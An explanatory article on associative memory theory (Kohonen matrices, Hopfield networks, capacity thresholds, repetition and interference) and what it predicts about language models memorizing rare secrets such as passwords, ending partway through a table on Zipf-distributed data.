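# Associative memory capacity and the verbatim memorization of rare secrets by language models

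## Verbatim memorization and associative memory: the basic ideas

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and it can reproduce some of that writing word for word, which is called verbatim memorization. The reproduced text includes long passages of novels and sometimes passwords or identity numbers that occur only a few times in the collection. Associative memory theory, a body of mathematics begun in the early 1970s, describes how many items a network can store and which of them get lost among the others. Researchers now describe parts of language models in its terms, so it might also predict which training sequences a model will reproduce.

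### Probabilities and training

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, called the prefix, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones added to the prefix. If the prefix is "Maria's door code is" and four digits follow, a model with no information about the code gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, and the whole code about 1/10,000. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 gives the whole code 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

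Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. At each position in the training text, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It then uses gradient descent, which moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The step is larger when the error is larger. The error is 0.9 if the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if it gave that digit a probability of 0.9. A sequence that the model already predicts well therefore changes the weights very little when it appears again.

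A sequence's repetition count is the number of times it occurs in the training data. Deduplication lowers this count by removing repeated or nearly repeated text.

### Memorization, extraction and exposure

A model has memorized a sequence verbatim if it gives that exact sequence a far higher probability than it would without the sequence in its training data. The comparison matters because a good model of English completes "Monday, Tuesday," correctly whether or not any particular document contained those words. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023. After training models on many random subsets of the data, one takes the average accuracy on a sequence for the models trained with it and subtracts the average for the models trained without it.

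Extraction means prompting a model to output a training sequence it has memorized. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a calibrated test for extraction claims, stresses that memorization is a property of the model itself and can occur without extraction. For example, suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5. The whole passage then has a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. If comparable text from outside the training data averages 0.1 per token, its probability is 10⁻⁵⁰, so the weights clearly hold information about the passage. Yet someone sampling from the model would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to see the passage once, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorized something.

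Researchers seldom know which secrets a real training set contains, so they plant their own. A canary is an invented record with a random secret, which they put into training data to test whether they can recover the secret afterwards. To score the result they use exposure, a measure that Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced together with canaries. It ranks the true secret among all the candidates by the probability the model gives them:

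exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1) = 13.29, the highest possible value. At rank 100 it is 6.64, and at rank 5,000 it is 1. Each additional unit of exposure halves the number of guesses that someone working down the list would need.

Even when a code ranks first, the model may not produce it, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, takes the most probable token at each step. The code 2893 could be the most probable of all 10,000 codes, but greedy decoding would still start with 0 if the thousand codes that begin with 0 had the highest combined probability.

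### A memory made from one matrix

An associative memory returns a stored item when given part of that item or a cue linked to it. The cue vector is the key, and the vector the memory should return is the value. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, trace the idea to Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 correlation matrix memory, which links keys to values that may be quite different from them. In the networks that John Hopfield made famous in 1982, the key and value are the same pattern, and a damaged copy serves as the cue for retrieving the intact one.

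Kohonen's memory is a single matrix W. To store a key-value pair, one adds to W the outer product of the value and the key, which is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of the value times the b-th entry of the key. To retrieve a value, one multiplies W by its key.

Let the value (1, 0) stand for the token "4" and (0, 1) for the token "7". The prefix "Maria's door code is" has the key (1, 0) and should return "4". The prefix "Omar's door code is" has the key (0, 1) and should return "7". The two keys are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is zero. The outer products add up to a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying this matrix by Maria's key gives (1, 0), a score of 1 for "4" and 0 for "7". Multiplying it by Omar's key gives (0, 1), so recall is perfect for both prefixes.

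But the two prefixes share most of their words, so it is more realistic to let their keys overlap. Change Omar's key to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but now has a dot product of 0.6 with Maria's. The matrix becomes

- row for "4": (1, 0)
- row for "7": (0.6, 0.8)

and Maria's key returns (1, 0.6). The unwanted 0.6 is interference, the contribution of other stored items to the memory's answer for one cue. The derivation in *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) splits every answer in this way: the correct value times the squared length of its key, plus every other value times the overlap between its key and the cue.

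Maria's code is still retrievable if the correct value only has to score higher than every competitor. This criterion is called top-1 retrieval, and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the natural one for a system that outputs only its best-scoring candidate. If Omar's pair is stored a second time, the row for "7" doubles to (1.2, 1.6), and Maria's key returns (1, 1.2), so the answer becomes "7". Maria's pair is still in the matrix, but her key no longer retrieves it. If her pair is also stored a second time, her key returns (2, 1.2), and the answer is "4" again.

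In this small memory, Maria's code can be retrieved only if her pair occurs more than 0.6 times as often as Omar's. If Omar's pair occurs ten times, Maria's must occur at least seven times. The threshold, six in this example, is a critical repetition count, the count above which a sequence can be retrieved according to interference theory.

Several competing pairs can together cause a retrieval error even when none would alone. If every pair again has one copy and we add a third pair, with key (0.6, −0.8) and value "7", Maria's key returns 1 for "4" and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for "7". In two dimensions, at most two keys can be mutually orthogonal. Large networks use many more dimensions, so their keys can overlap much less. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) notes that random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,024.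 One overlap this small is harmless, but a great many together may not be. Researchers therefore study a memory's load, the number of stored items relative to its size, and its capacity, the largest number of items, or of bits, that it can store and still retrieve by a stated criterion.

Interference also depends on how one writes to the matrix. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on editing image generators, describes Kohonen's alternative to summing outer products, which is to choose the matrix that minimizes the total squared error of recall. For Maria's key and Omar's overlapping one, that matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and it returns both values exactly. Gradient descent resembles this method more than it resembles summing outer products, because it also corrects errors.

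### Transformers as key-value memories

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process the vector at each position separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the rows of the first matrix as keys and the rows of the second as values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The layer outputs a sum of the values, each weighted by how closely the input matches its key. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for stored text.

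Geva and colleagues tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, found the 25 training prefixes that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Some were superficial, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes", while others, mostly in the upper layers, concerned a topic such as television shows. The values were harder to match to text. From the eleventh layer up, a value's top-ranked token matched the next token of its key's strongest prefix in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

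A typical input activated hundreds of keys at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. These results support the key-value description of the layer. They give much less support to the idea that each key-value pair holds one training passage, because most of the keys responded to patterns that many texts share.

A transformer's linear layers can also be seen as a memory closer to Kohonen's. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) uses a result from the 1960s to show that a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its starting weights plus a sum of outer products, one for each training input. Each outer product pairs a key, which is the input, with a value, which is the error signal that training sent back to the layer. On this account nothing is deleted, and only retrieval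 can fail. The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that anyone can separate one training example from the rest of the sum.

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) covers all these cases with one formula, in which the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by a function of the match between its key and the cue. In a linear layer, the function leaves the match unchanged. A sharper function suppresses weak matches. For example, raising the overlap of 0.6 to the fourth power reduces it to 0.13. Attention also fits the formula, but its keys come from the model's current input, so a secret that attention copies from the prompt need not be stored in the weights.

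*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) provides more direct evidence about stored sequences. The researchers trained small transformers on random 100-bit strings and replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through, and the models lost the old set. When the researchers restored the earlier feed-forward weights but kept the later attention weights, accuracy on the old strings rose above chance without further training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that language models' learning of memorized text is concentrated in feed-forward and lower layers, but concludes that the mechanism is spread across the whole model.

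The terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Associative memory | Language model |
|---|---|
| Key, or cue | The model's internal vector for a prefix |
| Value | A vector that raises the score of the next token in the continuation |
| Storage strength of a pair | Repetition count of the sequence |
| Interference | The effect of other training text on the scores after that prefix |
| Top-1 retrieval | Greedy decoding gives the next token of the training text |
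| Load | Amount of text to store relative to the number of weights |

A continuation of 50 tokens needs 50 retrievals in a row, each with a slightly longer prefix as its cue.

### What the mapping leaves out

Capacity calculations usually assume that the stored patterns are random and independent. In *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories*, Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2017) call this assumption convenient for analysis but probably unrealistic in applications. It clearly fails for ordinary prose, which is full of stock phrases. A transformer also learns its keys, so training can make the keys for two similar prefixes more distinct, and it may have to. Bietti and colleagues observe that a linear memory given the sum of two cues can only return the sum of their two answers. "Maria" and "door code" together need an answer that belongs to neither cue alone, so retrieving it takes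 a nonlinear layer.

Repetition is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a model has stored a string. The correction from each repetition shrinks as the model's prediction improves, and sometimes there is little to correct from the start. Schwarzschild and colleagues found, for example, that models hardly memorized a code they could copy from their input during training, even after extensive repetition.

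It is also unclear whether a passage is stored as one item. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), citing earlier experiments, describes a memorized paragraph as distributed over many triggers in the prefix, with the model's general command of language filling the gaps. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that networks often store associations in the geometric arrangement of their internal vectors, even when a plain lookup would fit the data equally well. A random password has little structure that such an arrangement could use, so this finding probably matters more for facts than for secrets.

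### The question and four views

Views differ on whether associative memory theory predicts which training sequences a language model memorizes and reproduces. On the interference view, a model retains a sequence only if its repetition count exceeds a critical value set by the rest of the data, so most rare secrets should be lost. On the ample-capacity view, nonlinear memories hold so much more than linear ones that interference need not erase even a sequence that occurs only a few times. The learning-speed view focuses on how much each training step writes into the weights, which varies with model size and the stage of training. On the long-tail view, rarity itself leads a model to memorize an example, because no general pattern covers it and only storing it will lower the loss.

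## How many associations a linear memory can hold

In the small memory above, Maria's code was lost because two overlaps of 0.6 added up to more than the correct score of 1. Capacity calculations add up overlaps in the same way for many random pairs, each stored with equal strength. The interference view, covered next, extends the calculation to pairs that occur different numbers of times. The result depends on the size of the matrix and on what counts as successful retrieval. Several published figures seem to conflict only because they are based on different criteria.

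### Signal and interference

Suppose a memory holds n key-value pairs, and every key and value is a random vector of d numbers with a length of about 1. The memory's matrix W has d² weights. Each value stands for one of n candidate answers, and a candidate's score is the dot product of its value vector with the memory's output.

When Kohonen's correlation matrix memory receives a stored key, the correct candidate's score contains one large term, the squared length of the key times the squared length of the value, which is about 1. Every other stored pair adds a product of two overlaps, one between keys and one between values. Each overlap is typically about 1/√d, so the product is about 1/d, and it is negative as often as positive. These terms therefore largely cancel, and the sum of n of them has a standard deviation of only √n/d. A wrong candidate's score has no large term, so it varies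 around zero with the same standard deviation.

The correct candidate has to beat the highest of all these wrong scores. The chance that a normally distributed score lies more than z standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among n scores, the highest should therefore lie near the point where n × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 ln n). The strongest competitor scores about √(2n ln n)/d, and retrieval breaks down when this reaches 1:

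d² = 2n ln n

For d = 1,000, the matrix has a million weights. With 10,000 pairs, wrong scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the highest is about 0.43, well below the correct answer's score of 1. With 100,000 pairs, the highest wrong score is about 1.5. The limit is about 46,500 pairs, or one pair for every 21 or 22 weights. Since picking one answer out of n takes log₂ n bits, the formula also implies a capacity of 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits per weight for any d.

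A stricter criterion would allow far fewer pairs. The matrix that minimizes squared error can return arbitrary values exactly only if the keys are linearly independent, and a space of 1,000 dimensions contains at most 1,000 such keys. Top-1 retrieval allows over forty times as many pairs because even a badly distorted output is correct if it is closer to the right candidate than to any other.

### The best matrix and the plain rule

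This derivation concerns a typical pair in one particular kind of matrix, but Barnfield and colleagues proved that the same threshold holds for linear memories in general. As n and d grow, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every pair if d² exceeds 2n ln n by any fixed percentage. In this limit, almost certainly no matrix does if d² falls short of 2n ln n by any fixed percentage.

Barnfield and colleagues prove the impossibility half by contradiction. To retrieve every association, the weights must satisfy n(n − 1) linear inequalities, one for each key and each wrong candidate. Below the threshold, they can multiply some of these inequalities by positive numbers and add them so that every weight cancels. The sum reduces to 0 > 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all the inequalities.

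In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same number using statistical physics. A matrix chosen without regard to the pairs ranks a given correct answer first with probability 1/n. If the pairs were independent, it would get all n right with probability (1/n)ⁿ, or e^(−n ln n). The matrix has d² weights with which to overcome these odds, which suggests that n ln n can grow only in proportion to d².

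The constant is harder to find because all keys share the same candidates, which makes the inequalities depend on one another. Giorlandino and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which each key has its own independent set of random candidates. They estimated the share of all matrices that solve it and found that this share vanishes when n ln n/d² reaches 1/2, which is the same threshold. They have since proved the result for the simplified problem. In their simulations, memories trained on the original and simplified problems began to fail at indistinguishable loads.

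Their proof also covers a matrix that is the product of two narrower ones, which is closer to the two-matrix layers of a transformer but lacks their nonlinear step. When the inner width is d/2, the limit on n ln n/d² drops only from 0.50 to 0.46, and at d/4 it is 0.31. For the original problem, they proved that such memories can reach these loads, but did not prove that these loads are the maximum.

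Kohonen's plain sum of outer products does worse than the best matrix, because interference moves the correct scores too. They vary around 1 with a standard deviation of √n/d. Among n correct scores, the unluckiest falls about √(2n ln n)/d below 1, while the strongest competitor for that key typically stands equally far above zero. All n pairs are safe only if these two distances together stay below 1, which requires

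d² > 8n ln n

Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain rule retrieves every pair above this constant of 8, and note that no smaller constant works for this rule. Giorlandino and colleagues reached the same figure with a heuristic argument. For d = 1,000, a constant of 8 allows about 13,200 pairs, compared with 46,500 for the best matrix.

Between those two numbers, the plain rule still retrieves most pairs. With 30,000 pairs, it would lose several percent. But if 5% of pairs failed independently, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of 50-token passages would be retrieved in full.

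To close the gap, Barnfield and colleagues reserve a small share of the dimensions and store all pairs by outer products in the rest. They then find the pairs whose correct score beats its competitors by too little, and use the reserved dimensions to add one more outer product for each, scaled to the shortfall. Like gradient descent, this procedure makes larger updates where the error is larger.

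Giorlandino and colleagues plotted the scores in memories with d = 150 and found that training left the scores of wrong answers normally distributed and moved those of correct answers into the upper tail. Near capacity, their theory predicts that the correct answers' scores cluster just above the strongest competitor's. The outer-product rule spreads them widely, so some are far higher than necessary and others are too low.

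When all pairs have equal strength, chance overlaps alone determine which ones the plain rule loses. The theory at this stage predicts how many associations survive, but not whether a password is more likely to be lost than a proverb.

### Hopfield networks: three criteria, three capacities

The older capacity results concern Hopfield networks, which have N neurons that each take the value +1 or −1. A stored pattern assigns a value to every neuron. The weight between two neurons is the sum, over all patterns, of the product of their values, divided by N. Retrieval starts with the neurons set to a damaged copy of a pattern, and each neuron then repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input. If the network holds p patterns and is in one of them, the input to a neuron is its correct value plus interference from the other patterns. This interference has a standard deviation of about √(p/N),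 and the neuron flips if the interference has the opposite sign to the correct value and a magnitude greater than 1.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated what happens when p grows in proportion to N. Up to p = 0.138N, the network settles into a state very close to the stored pattern, with at most about 1.5% of the neurons wrong. Beyond that point, no such state exists. The failure is sudden because the network feeds its output back into itself, so each wrong neuron adds interference to the input of all the others, and past the critical load the errors keep multiplying. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), by the same three physicists, reports simulations past that load in which the final state still slightly resembled the stored pattern but had too many errors to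 be useful.

In *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987), McEliece, Posner and colleagues required every neuron in a recalled pattern to be correct. They found that a network of N neurons can store up to N/(2 ln N) patterns if most of them must be exactly recoverable, but only N/(4 ln N) if all of them must be. As a fraction of N, both limits approach zero as the network grows, which seems to contradict the figure of 0.138N.

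A formula from Amit and colleagues removes the conflict. For small α = p/N, the expected number of wrong neurons in a retrieved pattern is

N × √(α/2π) × e^(−1/(2α))

At p = N/(2 ln N), the exponential equals 1/N, so the expected number of errors is below one. In a network of 10,000 neurons, this happens at 543 patterns. With 1,000 patterns, the formula gives about eight wrong neurons, which rules out exact recall but leaves the pattern recognizable. If every pattern has to be perfect, interference must not flip any of about N × p neurons, instead of N. The logarithm of N × p is roughly twice that of N, so the capacity roughly halves.

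Better rules for setting the weights raise the limit much further. In an optimal network, each neuron's N weights give it the right sign for all p patterns, and finding them again means solving a set of linear inequalities. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that random inequalities of this kind typically have a solution up to p = 2N. Hillar and Tran (2014), in *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks*, cite this as the limit for random patterns under any learning rule. Elizabeth Gardner derived the same number in the late 1980s from the volume of weight settings that store all the patterns, a method that Giorlandino and colleagues later adapted. Good algorithms can reach this limit, according to *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989). Gritsenko and colleagues report in their survey that the pseudoinverse rule, the Hopfield counterpart of minimizing squared error, achieves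 half as much.

| Weights | Criterion | Capacity | For N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer products | About 1.5% of neurons wrong | 0.138N | 1,380 |
| Outer products | Most patterns exact | N/(2 ln N) | 543 |
| Outer products | Every pattern exact | N/(4 ln N) | 271 |
| Pseudoinverse | Every pattern exact | N | 10,000 |
| Best possible | Every pattern exact | 2N | 20,000 |

These formulas describe very large networks and can be quite inaccurate for smaller ones. In *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks*, Sarup and Seok (2017) stored random patterns in simulated networks until exact recall failed. For networks of 1,000 to 10,000 neurons, N/(4 ln N) was only 52% to 54% of the measured capacity.

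A Hopfield network with N² weights stores a number of patterns proportional to N at best, while a linear memory of the same size stores a number of pairs proportional to N²/ln N. Much of this difference arises because a random Hopfield pattern contains N bits, but an answer picked from n candidates contains only log₂ n. In bits per weight, the Hopfield capacity is about 0.14 with outer products and 2 with the best weights, while the linear memory's is about 0.18 with outer products and 0.72 with the best matrix. The Hopfield figures overstate what a user can retrieve, because part of each pattern must be supplied as the cue. Gritsenko and colleagues cite estimates of just over 0.09 bits per connection for the information that an outer-product network adds when it corrects a damaged pattern.

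All of these limits assume random patterns. Hillar and Tran trained Hopfield networks on patterns that represent cliques, which are groups of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. After training on a tiny fraction of the possible cliques of a given size, the networks stored all of them. One network they designed has 8,128 neurons, holds about 10³⁷ cliques and can restore damaged ones. A single rule generates all of these cliques, so the network does not need separate room for each. No rule generates a random password from other passwords, so these limits apply more directly to secrets than to ordinary prose.

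### Past the top-1 limit

A linear memory read once has no feedback loop, and it degrades more gradually than a Hopfield network. If the number of pairs is a fixed multiple of d², top-1 retrieval of every pair is impossible in a large memory. The correct answer may still outrank nearly all its competitors, a weaker goal that Barnfield and colleagues call listwise retrieval.

They test for it by comparing the correct score with the average of the strongest competitors. If r is the fraction of competitors included in that average, a correct answer that beats it must lie within the top r of the ranking. The largest load n/d² at which a memory can pass this test for all but a vanishing fraction of pairs is

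α_c(r) = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Here κ is the average of the top fraction r of the standard normal distribution, φ is the density of that distribution, and Φ(κ) is the probability of a value below κ. For r = 0.01, κ is 2.67 and the critical load is 0.123. A memory with d = 1,000 can therefore hold about 123,000 pairs while keeping the correct answer in the top 1%, compared with 46,500 for top-1 retrieval.

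The correct answers rank higher than the top 1% cutoff because the criterion uses the average score of the top 1%, which is higher than the lowest score in that group. Just below the critical load, almost every correct answer should, according to the theory, rank at about the top 0.4%, or around 475th of 123,000. The true limit for a place in the top 1% may therefore be somewhat higher than 123,000 pairs. Ranks vary more under the plain outer-product rule. Under Barnfield and colleagues' approximation for that rule, about 30% of the correct answers would fall outside the top 1% at this load.

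Rank 475 among 123,000 candidates corresponds to an exposure of about 8. Someone who saw only the top-scoring candidate would conclude that the memory had lost the answer, but someone who could check candidates in order of score would find it after about 475 guesses. Guessing in random order would take about 61,500 guesses on average, or 130 times as many.

The figures of 46,500 and 123,000 come from asymptotic formulas, which become exact only as d grows without limit. The top-1 formula converges very slowly, and both research groups found that trained memories of moderate size hold more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, d² ≈ n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n), which fits their simulations closely and would raise the top-1 capacity at d = 1,000 to roughly 67,000 pairs. The listwise formula already matched their simulations well at d = 400.

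## The interference view: only sequences repeated often enough survive

The capacities above assume that each pair is stored once. In real training data, a software license can occur many thousands of times and a password posted on a forum only once or twice. On the interference view, how often a sequence is repeated determines whether a language model memorizes it. Each occurrence changes weights that also store other sequences, so repetition strengthens the model's memory of that sequence and interferes more with its recall of everything else.

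The strongest version of this view implies that rarity protects a secret. Training sets usually contain far more text than a model could memorize word for word, and frequent text takes up a disproportionate share of the model's capacity. A developer would not need to find a password that occurs only twice, because interference from the rest of the data would already have kept the model from memorizing it.

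### The critical repetition count

Let m_k be the repetition count of pair k. The outer-product rule adds the pair to the matrix at every occurrence, so its strength is m_k. In the earlier derivation, the correct score then rises from 1 to about m_k. Random contributions combine through their squares, so the standard deviation of the wrong scores changes from √n/d to √(m₁² + … + m_n²)/d. The correct score must still exceed √(2 ln n) of these standard deviations, so the memory retrieves pair k if

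m_k² > 2 ln n × (m₁² + m₂² + … + m_n²) / d²

The critical repetition count is the square root of the right-hand side. If every count is 1, the condition reduces to the earlier threshold, d² > 2n ln n.

Because interference depends on the squares of the counts, one pair with 30 copies interferes as much as 900 pairs with one copy each. Only relative counts determine which pairs survive. Training on the whole data set ten times multiplies every count by ten, but it also multiplies the critical count by ten, so on this account extra passes over the data don't help any more pairs survive.

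### A secret with five copies

A memory with d = 1,000 might store 100,000 pairs once each and 10,000 pairs 30 times each. The single pairs contribute 100,000 to the sum of squares and the repeated pairs contribute 9,000,000, so 9% of the pairs cause 99% of the interference. With n = 110,000, the critical count is √(2 × 11.6 × 9,100,000)/1,000, or about 14.5, so the memory retrieves the pairs stored 30 times and loses those stored once.

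A secret added with five copies scores about 5. Wrong candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 3.0, so the secret is only 1.7 standard deviations above their mean, and about 5% of wrong candidates typically score higher.

Cutting each of the 10,000 repeated pairs to one copy lowers the sum of squares to 110,000 and the critical count to about 1.6, so five copies of the secret are more than enough for it to survive. But a program that removes repeats everywhere would also cut the secret to one copy, which is again below the critical count.

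| Training data | Copies of the secret | Critical count | Candidates typically ahead of it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 5 | 14.5 | about 5,400 | 4.4 |
| Other repeats removed | 5 | 1.6 | none | 16.7 |
| All repeats removed | 1 | 1.6 | about 140 | 9.6 |

Removing all repeats reduces the number of guesses needed to find the secret from 5,400 to about 140, though the secret usually still does not rank first. The secret drops from five copies to one, but the interference shrinks by a factor of nine. A secret with ten or more copies would lose more from the removal than it gained.

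The pairs that used to have 30 copies also become harder to retrieve. All 110,000 pairs now have equal strength, but by the asymptotic formula even the best matrix of this size can hold only 46,500. The outer-product rule would retrieve about 9% of the pairs, those whose overlaps with other pairs happen to cause little interference.

A larger memory also lowers the threshold. At d = 3,000, with nine times as many weights, the critical count in the original data is 4.8, and five copies are just about enough. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) similarly reports that a model learns a fact only if its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold, which follows a power law in model size. The pattern held for invented biographies and, in three families of open models, for the popularity of the subjects in a set of trivia questions. But the paper derives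 the threshold from how much each use of limited capacity lowers the loss, so interference is not the only possible explanation for a threshold that depends on model size.

The same example shows a weakness of the view. To retrieve a pair that occurs once in the original data, the outer-product rule needs d of about 14,500, or roughly 1,900 weights per stored pair. The best matrix could retrieve all 110,000 pairs with d of about 1,600, because the inequalities that define top-1 retrieval do not depend on repetition counts. The rule loses the rare pairs because it strengthens the frequent ones so much. A training method that stopped strengthening pairs it already retrieved would leave more capacity for the rest.

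### When one competitor dominates

The formula thus assumes that strength grows in proportion to repetition count. It also assumes that keys and values are random and independent and that every pair has a different answer. Even under these assumptions, it describes only a typical pair. In the example, chance overlaps shift the correct scores by about 3 in either direction, so the chance of retrieval rises gradually around the threshold. A pair with 8 copies would have about a 5% chance of retrieval, and a pair with 19 copies about 95%.

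The formula also assumes that no single competitor is frequent enough to dominate the others. It counts only interference weakened by two small overlaps, one between keys and one between values. But each candidate answer's score also includes a contribution from its own stored pair, which is weakened only by the overlap between keys because the value matches itself perfectly. Barnfield and colleagues include this term in their expansion of the scores and show that it is negligible when all pairs have equal strength. For a pair with m_j copies, its typical size is m_j/√d.

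Suppose we add a cookie notice with 10,000 copies to the example. The formula then gives a critical count of about 50, so a secret with 60 copies should survive. But the score of the notice's answer has a standard deviation of 316 across keys. For about 42% of keys, that score exceeds 60 and the memory returns the notice instead of the secret. To rule this out, the square of the largest count must be well below 1/d of the sum of squares. The pairs with 30 copies meet this condition, since their squared count of 900 is about a tenth of 9,100. The notice's squared count is almost a thousand times the limit.

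### Hopfield networks with weighted patterns

Unequal strengths might have had a different effect in a Hopfield network, because errors feed back into the input. In *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model*, Karandashev, Kryzhanovsky and Litinskii (2012) gave each stored pattern a weight that increases by 1 each time the network is shown the pattern. They found that the network recalls only patterns above a critical weight. This critical weight depends on the whole distribution of weights, and they provide a procedure for computing it but no general formula.

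In their simplest case, one pattern has a weight of 2 and all the others have a weight of 1. The ordinary patterns can be recalled up to a load of 0.138 patterns per neuron, as in a standard network, and the double-weight pattern up to 0.805. Just before that higher limit, about 8% of the double-weight pattern's neurons are wrong, so the recall is loose. If we require the accuracy that ordinary patterns have at their own limit, with about 1.6% of neurons wrong, the same equation puts the double-weight pattern's limit at about 0.68, which is still almost five times the ordinary limit.

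When a pattern's weight τ is 3 or more, recall declines gradually as the load rises instead of failing suddenly, and it reaches zero at a load of 2(τ − 1)²/π. The weight needed to recall a heavy pattern therefore grows roughly with the square root of the load, as the critical count does in a linear memory.

Karandashev and colleagues tested these results in simulated networks of 1,000 to 30,000 neurons. At a load of 0.38, the theory predicted a critical weight of 1.5, and the match between the recalled state and the pattern jumped near that value. At a load of 3, recall began to improve well before the predicted weight of 3.17, but larger networks came closer to the prediction.

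They also found that, in a very large network, a heavy pattern has no effect on the other patterns' capacity until its weight reaches 5.57, beyond which their capacity falls. At a load of 0.12, the theory for infinitely large networks predicts that the ordinary patterns fail when the heavy one reaches a weight of 17.1. For a network of 30,000 neurons, a correction for finite size lowers this threshold to 7.1, which fits the simulations much better.

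Karandashev and colleagues report that an overloaded Hopfield network does not collapse completely when its patterns have unequal weights, because the heaviest patterns remain while the lighter ones drop out. Their results also show that the weights must be unequal enough. When they spaced the weights evenly between 0 and 1, the network recalled nothing above a load of 0.47. Additional patterns kept increasing the sum of the squared weights, but no pattern had a weight above 1 to overcome it.

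They compare their results with an earlier estimate of the critical weight, √(2 ln N/N), for weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the weighted retrieval condition with the number of neurons N in place of d² and ln N in place of ln n. For weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate implies that the network recalls the heaviest (1/π)√(3N/ln N) patterns. With 10,000 neurons that is about 18 patterns, whereas the network could recall 543 exactly if they all had equal weight. Simulations agreed well with the theory. The heaviest pattern alone accounts for 61% of the sum of squares, so the network recalls few patterns despite having 100 million connections.

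### Keeping the newest patterns instead

Older proposals avoid the total collapse by letting new patterns erase old ones. The physicist Giorgio Parisi suggested in 1986 that each connection should have a maximum strength. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) recounts that Parisi's simulated network of N neurons could retrieve roughly the last 0.04N patterns, however many it had seen. Nadal and colleagues proposed a similar memory in the same year. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes a version in which all the weights decay slightly over time, so older patterns shrink and the network never reaches its critical load.

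*Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) points out that these memories have much lower capacity. A network of 10,000 neurons would keep about 400 patterns under Parisi's rule, compared with 1,380 in a standard network that stops learning before it is overloaded.

Lepre shows that Parisi's network is equivalent to a Hopfield network whose pattern weights decline with age, plus random noise. Interference is the same for patterns of every age, and the old ones disappear because their signal fades. Raising the maximum strength makes the signal last longer but also adds noise, so an intermediate value works best. Karandashev and colleagues obtained a similar capacity, about 0.05N, by giving patterns weights that shrink by a constant factor from one to the next.

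In memories that overwrite, each pattern's strength therefore still competes with the combined strength of the rest, but that strength also depends on when the pattern was stored. As training continues, decaying weights make each copy of a secret count for less, so five early copies could count for less than one late copy. In the plain interference view, the order of the training data makes no difference.

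### Zipf-distributed data

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the x-th most common item has a frequency proportional to x^(−α). Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, calculated how accurately a linear memory recalls answers when its inputs follow this distribution. An input could be a sequence of words, and its answer would be the next word. Each input has one correct answer, but many inputs can share the same answer. The error is the probability that the memory gives a wrong answer to an input drawn at random from the data, so a mistake on a rare input adds little to the error.

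They compared several rules for how strongly to store each pair. The error rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the last two assume α above 1 and unlimited training data.

| What the memory stores | Error | Error for α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, with equal strength | High until d exceeds the number of inputs, then falls quickly toward zero | – |
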